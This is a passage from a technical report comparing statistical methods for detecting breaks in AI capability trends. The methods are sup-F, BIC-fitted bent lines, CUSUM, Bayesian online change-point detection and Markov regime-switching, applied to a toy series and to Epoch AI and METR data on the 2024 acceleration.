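Two other features of benchmark data make the standard table unreliable. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) found that the table performs poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent, so that each value stays close to the last, and when the noise is larger in some periods than in others. The noise in the ECI varies considerably. Epoch AI's interval is about 18 points wide for GPT-3.5, from 2022, and about 7 for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. O'Reilly and Whelan recommend a "wild bootstrap", in which the analyst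 generates many artificial series that have no break but whose noise varies in size as the real noise does, then checks how often they produce an $F$ as large as the real one.

The search range also limits how early a test can warn of a break. Hansen recommends leaving 15% of the observations at each end out of the search, because a trend estimated from one or two observations can be badly wrong. In a series of 20 models, this rules out finding a break among the last three, which matter most for a forecast. Andrews later designed a test for the end of a series, which compares the errors in the last few observations with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. But to show that errors as large as the latest ones occur less than one time in twenty, an analyst needs at least twenty earlier stretches, which takes more than five years of quarterly data.

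### Several breaks, bent lines and BIC

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding more than one break in a series. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimize the total squared error. Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical, so their algorithm first calculates the squared error of every possible segment, then finds the best combination of segments without trying them all. A series of eight quarters, for example, has only 36 possible segments.

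Analysts can also look for breaks one at a time. They find the best single break, split the series there and test each part again. In the example, the halves are 1, 3, 2, 2 and 5, 3, 4, 4. Splitting either half down the middle gives two equal averages, so $F$ is zero and there is no sign of a second break. As Hansen explains, if a long series has two breaks and the analyst allows for only one, the estimate will fall on one of them. A monitor that always fits a single break to the whole history of AI could therefore keep reporting an old change and miss a new one. Testing only the data since the last known break avoids this, but leaves a shorter series.

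The tests so far used quarterly gains. Most work on AI progress instead fits lines to the scores themselves and requires the lines to meet at the break:

$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The slope is $b$ before time $\tau$ and $b + c$ afterwards. The analyst tries many values of $\tau$ and keeps the one that gives the smallest squared error. Because the line cannot jump, this fit can represent a slope change but not a level shift.

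To decide whether the bend is worth having, many analysts use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra complexity:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{S}{n} + p\ln n.$$

$S$ is the squared error, $p$ is the number of fitted quantities, and a lower BIC is better. For the example gains, a single average has $S = 12$ and $p = 1$, so its BIC is 5.3. One break has $S = 4$ and $p = 3$ (two averages and the date), so its BIC is 0.7. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the break are about $e^{(5.3 - 0.7)/2}$, or 10 to 1.

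BIC is also a large-sample approximation, and in short series it can lead to absurd fits. Five breaks would divide the gains into six segments (1; 3; 2, 2; 5; 3; 4, 4). Each segment fits perfectly, so $S$ is zero and BIC is minus infinity, the lowest possible value. If the analyst requires each segment to contain at least two quarters, one break again has the lowest BIC, so the result depends on that requirement.

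### Testing as each score arrives

All of these tests assume a finished set of data. Suppose an evaluator instead reruns the sup-F test on the example after every quarter, with at least two quarters on each side of the break. The largest $F$ is 1.2 after five quarters, 5.3 after six, 8.6 after seven and 12 after eight. The alarm comes after seven quarters with a critical value of 7.87, and after eight with 8.68. If the dangerous capability arrives at the end of the sixth quarter, as in the earlier scenario with 8 points to go, both alarms come after it.

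Rerunning the test also removes its protection against false alarms. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, proved that an evaluator who keeps repeating a one-off test as data arrive will, with probability one, eventually report a break that isn't there. After $n$ observations, a running total of noise is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times the standard deviation of the noise. A one-off test uses a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ as its limit, such as $1.96\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, but over an unlimited time the total will eventually exceed any such limit and trigger a false alarm.

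Chu and colleagues therefore proposed two procedures with limits that hold over the whole monitoring period. Both start with a stretch of history that the analyst believes was stable. The fluctuation procedure re-estimates the trend as data arrive and raises an alarm when the new estimate moves too far from the historical one. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure adds up the forecast errors and raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary that widens over time.

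A simplified CUSUM shows the effect on the example. Take the first four quarters as the stable history, and suppose the analyst knows that the average gain was 2 and that the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma$, was 1. Let $C_n$ be the sum of all the deviations from 2 up to quarter $n$, and let $m = 4$ be the length of the history. One suitable rule is to raise an alarm when

$$|C_n| > \sigma\sqrt{n\left(7.78 + \ln\frac{n}{m}\right)}.$$

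If nothing changes, the chance that the total ever crosses this boundary is about 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

| Quarter | Gain | Running total $C_n$ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 8.2 |

By the eighth quarter, the total is just below the boundary. Another gain of 4 would raise it to 10, above the ninth quarter's boundary of 8.8. A doubled growth rate therefore takes five quarters to trigger an alarm, even though the analyst knew the old average and the noise exactly from the start. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the time to detection depends on the size of the change, so a larger speed-up would trigger an alarm sooner. Their guarantee against false alarms assumes a long history, which AI evaluators don't have.

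### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues applied a retrospective test to real AI data by fitting a single bend to their general index and letting the data choose its date. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the slope more than doubled after the bend. The best-fitting date was April 2024. The index rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95, so the acceleration narrowly missed their threshold.

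Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on the ECI, using 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a record and entered the frontier series. Epoch AI tested 5,000 possible break dates, excluding the first and last tenth of the range, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The growth rate rose from 8.3 ECI points a year before that date to 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

The evidence for the bend is moderate. The bent line had a better BIC than the single straight line (47.0 versus 50.4), which Epoch AI converts to a Bayes factor of 5.7. This means the data are about 6 times as likely under the bent line, compared with 10 times in the example series. The published figures also imply that the bend removed only about 40% of the straight line's squared error. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier models 2,000 times with replacement, the bent line had the better BIC in about 80%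 of the samples.

The same resampling gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The interval for the ratio is so wide that the difference between the estimate of 1.95 and an alarm level of 2 is meaningless. A rule that compares a single estimate with a fixed cut-off will often succeed or fail by luck, so a developer would do better to estimate the probability that the ratio exceeds the cut-off.

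Dating a break is difficult in economics too. For US GDP, Hansen's interval for the break date ran from 1979 to 1982 under one standard method, and from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011 under a more cautious one. The data barely determine the April 2024 date, so looking for the cause of the break in that month's events is unreliable.

The analyses by Ho and colleagues and by Epoch AI are not independent, since the ECI grew out of the earlier index and both use Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. METR's time horizon provides a more independent check, though it may share some of the distortions that Lewis described. Epoch AI found that the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. In its original paper, METR had suggested a larger change in 2024, from a doubling time of seven months to four, which Ho and colleagues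 translate into a slope ratio of 1.75. Progress sped up during 2024 on all of these measures, but the timing and size of the change differ between them.

### Eight curves on four measures

A bent line can fit the data better than a straight one even if the real trend is a smooth curve. Epoch AI had not compared its bent ECI line with smooth exponential growth. In April 2026, its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* made the broader comparison by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML.

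| Curve | Form | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Different level and rate for reasoning models |
| Bent line | At most one bend, if BIC favours it | One change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rate rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
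| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, $p > 1$ | Rate keeps rising, at a pace set by $p$ |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rate multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Index becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions, using an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added the later observations one at a time, refitting every curve and measuring the errors again after each addition. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each fitting period. It also checked whether a different curve ranked first when it left out one observation at a time, or a block of days in the daily versions of the data.

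Fitting a separate line to reasoning models succeeded on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, which is good evidence that progress on those measures departed from a single straight line. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change, because nobody could have fitted that separate line in June 2024. Epoch AI also drew up its list of curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered.

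On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Most tasks in the other three measures are in programming and mathematics, which suit that kind of training because a computer can check the answers. If this explanation is right, the acceleration of 2024 was partly confined to skills that developers could train in this way. However, the WeirdML series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real break.

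Epoch AI could not determine which kind of acceleration had occurred, because on any one measure, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split. Suppose an index follows Epoch AI's earlier slopes, rising by 8.3 points a year for two years and by 15.5 points a year for the next two. A quadratic curve can stay within 0.9 points of this bent line for all four years, while the 90% interval for a single recent frontier model is usually at least 4 points wide. No test could reliably distinguish the two from a couple of dozen such scores. But when both are extended past the data, the quadratic is 6 points above the bent line after one year and 15 points above it after two.

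Whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating affects safety planning. After a single break, a developer can measure the new rate and use it until the trend changes again. If progress accelerates smoothly, every measured rate is soon out of date, and there is no break date to detect.

### Whether reasoning models explain the break

In an update based on data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier of reasoning models had advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. The frontier of other models advanced by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A single straight line still fits the reasoning frontier up to June 2026, but Anthropic reports a further break in late 2025 on its own index.

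The best estimate for the break in the ECI is April 2024, and the 90% interval ends in August, before the first reasoning models came out. These dates don't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because a continuous bent line cannot represent the jump that came with them. On the day of their release, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for the others. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. A fit that must join two such lines will therefore place the bend months too early, even if nothing changed before September.

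A data revision may also have affected the estimated break date. Epoch AI's earlier analysis listed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 and scoring 132.3. The September 2026 data list two versions, one from May 2024 scoring 127.2 and one from September 2024 scoring 132.7. The earlier data therefore placed a high score about four months sooner, just after the estimated break.

Still, reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, because progress among other models also seems to have sped up in early 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set a new record nearly a year later with only 126.5. Over the following year, the best score among models without reasoning rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one, though the flat year could be partly noise, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by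 about 5 points in either direction.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its division of models into two kinds is imprecise. Over the same few months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer, used more reinforcement learning after the main phase of training, and taught models to write out intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning could also have improved models that don't write out their reasoning. The data support a link between the acceleration and these changes as a group, but can't show how much each contributed.

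### What a forecaster in September 2024 would have missed

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend in their index from the start of September 2024 and found that the forecast was slightly too low over the following year. They had deliberately chosen the worst possible date for the forecast, just before reasoning models arrived. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

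On the ECI, the error depends on the rate the forecaster assumed. A forecaster could start from the best score in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points, and add 8.3 points a year, the rate Epoch AI later estimated for the period before the break.

| Date | Record-setting model | Forecast | Actual score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 134.1 | 142.7 | 8.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 139.4 | 150.0 | 10.6 |
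| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 145.3 | 161.7 | 16.4 |

Just over half of the final error had appeared by December 2024, after barely three months. This early error came mostly from the jump, and the rest of the final error built up more slowly because the growth rate had also changed. A forecaster who treated o1 as a one-off level shift would have raised the starting point to 142.7 and kept the old rate. That would have cut the error in April 2026 to about 8 points, which is still almost a year of progress at the old rate.

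A break test would have helped little at the start of September 2024, because only three models had set records since the beginning of April. Together they had raised the frontier by 3.5 points, less than the uncertainty in some individual scores. The release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September was more informative than the series up to that date. OpenAI had clearly trained a new kind of model, and both scored well above the old trend. That was reason to question the old growth rate at once, although a single release could not show what the new rate would be.

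## Bayesian online change-point detection

Bayesian online change-point detection gives a probability of change after every new score. It lets the analyst state beforehand how likely a change is and what growth might look like after one. In September 2024, an analyst could have used these assumptions to account for the news that OpenAI had trained a new kind of model. A structural-break test could not have included that news because it uses only the series of scores. Adams and MacKay, in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, and Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, published closely related versions of the method in 2007.

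### The recursion

The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. After five quarterly observations, the run length is five if nothing has changed, and four, three, two or one otherwise. The method gives each possible run length a weight and updates all the weights with each new observation.

The analyst has to supply a hazard rate and a prior. The hazard rate $h$ is the probability that a new regime begins with the next observation. With quarterly observations, a constant hazard of 1/20 means that regimes last 20 quarters on average. The prior is the distribution assumed for a new regime's growth rate before any data from that regime arrive.

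Let $x_t$ be the gain in quarter $t$, and let $w_t(r)$ be the weight on run length $r$ once the analyst has seen that gain. Let $\pi_t(r)$ be the predictive probability of $x_t$ (strictly, a probability density), based on the $r$ observations before it. For $r = 0$ there are no such observations, so the forecast comes from the prior alone. The update has three steps:

$$\text{growth:}\quad w_t(r+1) = w_{t-1}(r)\,(1-h)\,\pi_t(r)$$

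$$\text{change:}\quad w_t(1) = h\,\pi_t(0)\sum_r w_{t-1}(r)$$

$$\text{normalisation:}\quad P(r_t = r \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \frac{w_t(r)}{\sum_j w_t(j)}$$

In the growth step, the old regime continues and its run length rises by one. The better a run length predicted the new gain, the more of its weight it keeps. The change step adds up the weight from every run length and multiplies the total by the hazard and by the likelihood of the new gain under the prior. Normalisation makes the weights add up to 1. The recursion starts with $w_1(1) = \pi_1(0)$.

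These equations score the first gain of a new regime under the prior, as Fearnhead and Liu do. Adams and MacKay instead set the run length to zero at a change and score the latest observation under the old regime. With a constant hazard, their probability of run length zero therefore equals the hazard whatever the data. Evidence of a change appears in the probability of run length one, once the next observation arrives, so an alarm set on run length zero in their algorithm would not detect the change.

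### The example series

Take a hazard of 1/20, noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a prior for each regime's average gain that is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Gundersen (2020), in *Implementing Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gives the forecast for this case. After $r$ gains in a regime, the estimated average $m_r$ and its variance $v_r$ are

$$v_r = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{r}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m_r = v_r\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\text{sum of the } r \text{ gains}}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

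where $\mu_0 = 3$ and $\sigma_0 = 2$ describe the prior and $\sigma = 1$ is the noise. The forecast for the next gain is normal with mean $m_r$ and variance $v_r + \sigma^2$.

The simplest calculation compares two histories, one with no change and one in which a new regime began in quarter five. If nothing has changed, the first four gains of 1, 3, 2 and 2 give a forecast of 2.06 for the fifth, with a standard deviation of 1.11. The actual gain of 5 is 2.6 standard deviations above that forecast and has a probability density of 0.011. If a new regime has begun, the forecast is 3 with a standard deviation of 2.24, and the density is 0.120. The gain is therefore 11 times as probable under a change (a Bayes factor of 11). The hazard gives prior odds of 1 to 19 for a change, so the posterior odds are 11/19, or 0.58, and the probability of a change is 0.58/1.58, or 0.37.

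| Quarter | Gain | Forecast if no change | Forecast if change | Bayes factor so far | Probability of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.06 ± 1.11 | 3.00 ± 2.24 | 11.0 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.62 ± 1.09 | 4.60 ± 1.34 | 4.7 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.68 ± 1.08 | 3.89 ± 1.20 | 8.9 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.86 ± 1.07 | 3.92 ± 1.14 | 14.6 | 0.43 |

Four quarters after growth doubled, the method still gives no change a slightly higher probability than a change. One reason is that the no-change forecast adapts to the new data. It climbs from 2.06 to 2.86, so a gain of 4 is soon only mildly surprising, and neither of the last two gains doubles the odds of a change. The gain of 3 in quarter six also fits the no-change forecast better, which cancels more than half of the evidence from quarter five. Markov regime-switching models respond faster to the same numbers if the analyst fixes the slow and fast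 growth rates in advance.

Later data would help little. If every further gain were 4, the probability would pass one half in the ninth quarter and reach only 0.72 in the twelfth. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which looks for change points within a language model's output, accepts a change when it is more than nine times as probable as no change. The example would not meet that standard until quarter 24. Four quarters are too few to establish the old growth rate firmly, so even a long run of fast growth can be partly explained by an old rate that was higher than it seemed.

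The two-way comparison also uses the correct date of the change, which a live analyst wouldn't know. The full recursion weighs every possible date and allows several changes. After the eighth quarter, it gives a probability of 0.40 to no change, 0.33 to a current regime that began in quarter five, and 0.27 to one that began in another quarter. Before any data, the hazard alone implied a probability of 0.70 for no change. An alarm that rings when a change is more likely than not would go off after quarter eight, two quarters after the dangerous capability arrives in the earlier scenario.

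The method quickly lowers the probability of an apparent break when later gains don't support it. If the sixth gain had been 2 instead of 3, the two-way probability would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.08.

### How much the answer depends on the prior

With eight observations, the analyst's assumptions matter as much as the data. This table gives the two-way probability after quarter eight for different hazards and different standard deviations of the prior.

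| Hazard per quarter | Prior s.d. 2 | Prior s.d. 5 | Prior s.d. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1/20 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 1/40 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Doubling the hazard roughly doubles the odds of a change. Widening the prior, even to express ignorance, strengthens the bias towards no change. A standard deviation of 10, for example, spreads the forecast for a new regime over gains from about −17 to 23, so any particular gain becomes improbable. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) make the same point formally in *Bagel*: the prior on the size of a change must be proper, meaning that its total probability is 1. A prior spread evenly over all possible sizes doesn't give a well-defined probability of change.

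For AI progress, a prior of this kind can draw on the 2024 break. Epoch AI's growth rates for the ECI are equivalent to about 2.1 points a quarter before the break and 3.9 after it. A normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 comfortably covers both. It also gives a 7% probability to a negative average gain, which is impossible in a frontier series, so an analyst should truncate the prior at zero or use a distribution that stays above zero. The prior should also give slower growth a substantial probability, because allowing only accelerations would tend to bias the analysis toward detecting them.

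The choice of hazard is harder to defend. If an analyst starts out thinking every hazard equally likely and then counts one break in the 16 quarters from December 2021 to December 2025, the 90% range for the hazard runs from about 2% to 26% a quarter, or from one break in 11 years to one a year. This range includes 1/20, but it also includes values that would reverse the conclusion in the example. Estimating the hazard from the 2024 break and then using it to detect the same break would also count the evidence twice, so the estimate is legitimate only for later data.

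A defensible report would therefore give the probability for a range of hazards, or give the Bayes factor and let readers apply their own prior odds. Yang and colleagues base their alarm on a Bayes factor averaged over all possible dates of a single change. With equal weight on every date, the average in the example is 3.7 after quarter five, then 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 after the next three quarters. These averages are much lower than the 14.6 for the correct date because most of the other dates fit badly. Yang and colleagues set the alarm threshold by running the detector on data without a change, so the assumed overall probability of a change does not affect when the alarm is triggered.

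They also point out that a large change long ago would probably have set off the alarm already, so a monitor that has not raised an alarm should put less probability on early dates. A simple remedy is to make the probability of a change $k$ observations ago proportional to $p^k$, with $p$ at or below 1, and to hold the overall probability of change constant.

The analyst can also use the hazard to include outside knowledge. Fearnhead and Liu allow it to depend on how long the current regime has lasted, and note that it could also depend on the date. Suppose a developer announces a new training method just before the example's fifth quarter, and the analyst raises the hazard for that quarter to 1/4. The gain of 5 immediately raises the two-way probability to 0.79, and it stays at or above 0.6 in the following quarters. This is the fastest warning any method has given on the example so far,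 but it depends mostly on the analyst's judgement about the announcement. Even if the sixth gain had been 2, the probability would have been 0.35.

### A trend in each segment

Working with gains is convenient but magnifies measurement error. The alternative is to fit a line to the scores themselves within each regime. Gong, Nemeth and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Soil Drydown Behaviour with Adaptive Bayesian Online Changepoint Analysis*, write the line in segment $j$, which begins after time $\tau_j$, as

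$$y_t = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,(t - \tau_j) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The recursion stays the same, except that $\pi_t(r)$ becomes the forecast from a regression on the last $r$ scores, averaged over all plausible intercepts and slopes. Fearnhead and Liu's version can also weigh several types of curve in each segment. Gong and colleagues, who model soil moisture, let each segment be either an exponential decay or a constant level. An analyst of AI progress could consider a straight line and an accelerating curve, but could rarely distinguish them from only a few scores.

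In this form each regime has its own intercept and slope, so the line may jump at the change. That suits the arrival of reasoning models, which brought both a jump and faster growth. But the first score after a change gives almost no information about the new slope, because for any slope, a jump of the right size would fit that score exactly. Estimating the slope takes at least two scores, and usually several more if the scores are noisy.

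Requiring the lines to meet removes that freedom, but it creates a technical problem. The basic recursion assumes that data after a change are independent of the regime before it, whereas a line that must start where the last one ended depends on it. *Efficient Bayesian analysis of multiple changepoint models with dependence across segments* (2009) handles several linked segments with an approximation, since the cost of the exact calculation grows exponentially. Yang and colleagues allow at most one change, which makes the exact calculation manageable. If $\gamma_1$ is the change in intercept and $\gamma_2$ the change in slope, they make the lines meet at $\tau$ by requiring

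$$\gamma_1 + \tau\gamma_2 = 0.$$

With long series, analysts often have to discard improbable change dates to save computing time. Yang and colleagues show that this is risky. In one simulation, the change came after 1,500 observations. By observation 1,600, the usual shortcut had discarded dates that turned out to be highly probable at observation 2,000. The problem was worst for changes in slope without a jump, which take time to show. A series of 20 frontier models is short enough to keep every date.

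### Outliers, irregular dates and uneven errors

A single outlier can look like a new regime. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the recursion to data that contain outliers. The general approach gives every regime a small chance of producing an extreme value. Suppose one gain in ten has noise with a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. If the first four gains in the example were ordinary, the Bayes factor after quarter five falls from 11 to 7, and the probability of change falls from 0.37 to 0.27.

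In a series of gains, a level shift appears as a single extreme value, so a robust detector will tend to ignore it and respond only to a lasting change in the growth rate. This is useful to a developer deciding whether to shorten a timetable, but ignoring the shift would be a mistake for a developer who needs to know how much of the safety buffer is left.

Irregular release dates require two adjustments. The chance of a change should depend on the time between models, so if $\Delta$ is the gap in quarters, the hazard for that gap is $1-(1-h)^\Delta$. With $h = 1/20$, this is 1.7% for a gap of one month and 9.8% for half a year. The expected gain should also grow with the gap. If a regime's average growth is $\mu$ points a quarter, the gain $g_i$ between models $i-1$ and $i$ is approximately

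$$g_i \sim \text{Normal}\big(\mu\Delta_i,\ \sigma^2\Delta_i + s_i^2 + s_{i-1}^2\big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance from uneven progress in one quarter, and $s_i$ is the standard error of model $i$'s score. Uneven progress accumulates over a longer gap, but measurement error doesn't.

The standard errors can come from an index that estimates them, such as the current ECI or *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which rates models on four skills and gives an uncertainty for each ability. An analyst who ignores these errors can overstate the probability of change about fivefold. If the fifth score in the example has a standard error of 2 points, roughly what an interval 7 points wide implies, the Bayes factor after quarter five drops from 11 to 1.4, and the probability of change drops from 0.37 to 0.07.

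The formula still treats neighbouring gains as independent, although they share the error in the score between them. Fitting lines to the scores instead of the gains avoids this. Errors across an index are also correlated, because one fit produces all the scores. A careful analyst would therefore run the detector on many plausible versions of the whole index and check whether it still raises the alarm.

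### Where evaluators have tried such detectors

No published work appears to apply Bayesian online change-point detection to a time series of frontier AI capabilities. The existing work, such as Epoch AI's curve fitting, is retrospective. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* uses BIC to compare a straight line with a bent one on METR's time horizons, and finds that the bent one scores better. Ho and colleagues tested their detector on artificial data, where it raised many false alarms.

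Software companies have more experience with change-point detection. They run the same speed tests on every version of a program and look for lasting slowdowns, which resembles running the same benchmarks on successive models. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors on test results from MongoDB, GraalVM and SAP HANA. Adams and MacKay's method was the only online one. Fourteen experts marked where they saw changes, and the researchers scored each detector against those marks using F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of changes it found and has a maximum of 1.

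Across the 12 methods, the average was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series. The researchers found the best settings by checking against the correct answers, so 0.90 is an upper limit that a live monitor could not count on reaching. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Default scores varied with the data, from 0.84 on GraalVM, whose series were mostly stable, to 0.65 on SAP HANA. An evaluator of frontier models has one short series and no answers to tune against, so the default figures are the better guide, though they come from much richer data.

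The experts often disagreed. All five who examined a series agreed on only 618 of the 5,815 changes that at least one expert marked. Costa and colleagues treated two marks as the same change if they were within five data points of each other. In quarterly data, five points would span more than a year.

The existing alarm at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares at least 12 measurements before a suspected change with 12 after it. Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, found that 12.5% of the alarm's alert groups were false and that 6.8% contained a problem that engineers had to add by hand. They tested 25 other detectors, nine of them online, on 174 series that Mozilla's engineers had labelled. Some offline and hybrid methods found more of the real changes, but they also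 raised many false alarms. Letting several methods vote worked better, raising F1 by 11%.

Two studies use change-point detection on AI training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and other change-point methods to saved copies of a language model to find the training step at which the model begins to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested a non-Bayesian online detector. They trained two agents to cooperate, changed the goal after 20,000 episodes, and compared three ways of preparing the agents' rewards for the same statistical test.

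With smoothed rewards, the detector reported the change after 104 episodes on average, but it had already raised about 298 false alarms. With raw rewards, it raised no false alarms but detected the change in only one of three runs, more than 18,000 episodes late. A version that also measured how sharply the smoothed rewards were changing took 251 episodes to detect the change and raised about 11 false alarms beforehand. Delays varied widely even among three runs of the same experiment.

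Software engineers and researchers who train small agents can also generate more data when they suspect a change. Mozilla automatically tests the versions between two suspicious measurements and repeats each test several times before deciding which version caused the change. An evaluator of frontier models can repeat a benchmark to reduce measurement error, but can't create models between two releases.

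Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) show in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* that a detector that misses one change can also miss the next, because its baseline mixes data from before and after the first. For example, if growth rose from 2 points a quarter to 4 and the detector missed the change, the average over equal periods at each rate would be 3, and a later slowdown to 3 would look like no change. Bayesian online detection offers some protection because it keeps some probability on shorter run lengths and can raise that probability when later data favour them.

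## Markov regime-switching models

A Markov regime-switching model assumes that a series moves between a few states, each with its own growth rate, whereas Bayesian online detection lets a new regime have almost any growth rate. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989), the economist James Hamilton fitted such a Markov model to postwar US output. The model picked out periodic shifts from growth to contraction, and Hamilton proposed it as an objective way to define recessions.

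### Hidden states and transition probabilities

In the simplest version, the gain in quarter $t$ is

$$x_t = m_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state, either slow ($S$) or fast ($F$), $m_{s_t}$ is that state's average gain, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The state is hidden because the analyst observes only the gain. A gain of 3 could be a good quarter in the slow state or a poor one in the fast state.

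Transition probabilities describe how the state changes. Let $p_S$ be the chance that a slow quarter follows a slow quarter, and $p_F$ the chance that a fast one follows a fast one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one, however long the current regime has lasted. If the chance of staying is $p$, a regime lasts exactly $n$ quarters with probability $p^{n-1}(1-p)$, so its expected length is

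$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

A regime with a 0.95 chance of continuing each quarter lasts 20 quarters on average. Hamilton, in *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, uses 0.944 for US expansions and 0.696 for recessions, so expansions last about 18 quarters on average and recessions just over 3.

### The filter on the example series

Hamilton's filter calculates the probability of each state in two steps. Let $q_t$ be the probability of the fast state once the analyst has seen the gain in quarter $t$, and $\hat q_t$ the probability just before. With $f_F$ and $f_S$ for the probability densities of a gain in each state,

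$$\text{predict:}\quad \hat q_t = p_F\,q_{t-1} + (1-p_S)(1-q_{t-1})$$

$$\text{update:}\quad q_t = \frac{\hat q_t\, f_F(x_t)}{\hat q_t\, f_F(x_t) + (1-\hat q_t)\, f_S(x_t)}$$

The predict step allows for a switch between quarters. The update step is Bayes' rule.

For the example series, we assume average gains of 2 in the slow state and 4 in the fast state, noise with a standard deviation of 1, a 0.95 chance of staying in either state, and a 0.05 chance that the series starts in the fast state. In the update, a gain of $x$ multiplies the odds of the fast state by $e^{2(x-3)}$. A gain of 3, halfway between the averages, leaves the odds unchanged, while a gain of 4 multiplies them by 7.4 and a gain of 2 divides them by 7.4.

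| Quarter | Gain | Probability of fast state before | Odds multiplied by | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 | 55 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.72 | 7.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 7.4 | 0.99 |

In the fifth quarter, for instance, the predict step raises the probability from 0.009 to 0.058, or odds of 0.062. Multiplying by 55 gives odds of 3.4, which is a probability of 0.77.

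The filter also forecasts the next gain. After quarter five, the expected gain is 0.74 × 4 + 0.26 × 2, or about 3.5 points. In the earlier scenario, the dangerous capability is then 3 points away, so the forecast correctly implies that the developer has only one quarter left, rather than the two it would expect at the old rate of 2 points a quarter.

### Why it is so much faster

Bayesian online detection was slower on the same gains because it had to learn both growth rates from the data, whereas here the analyst supplied them. The previous section's comparison between no change and a change in quarter five can show how much knowing each rate speeds up detection. The hazard is again 1/20, and any unknown rate has the same prior as before.

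| Growth rates known in advance | Probability of change after quarter 5 | After quarter 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Slow rate only | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.99 |

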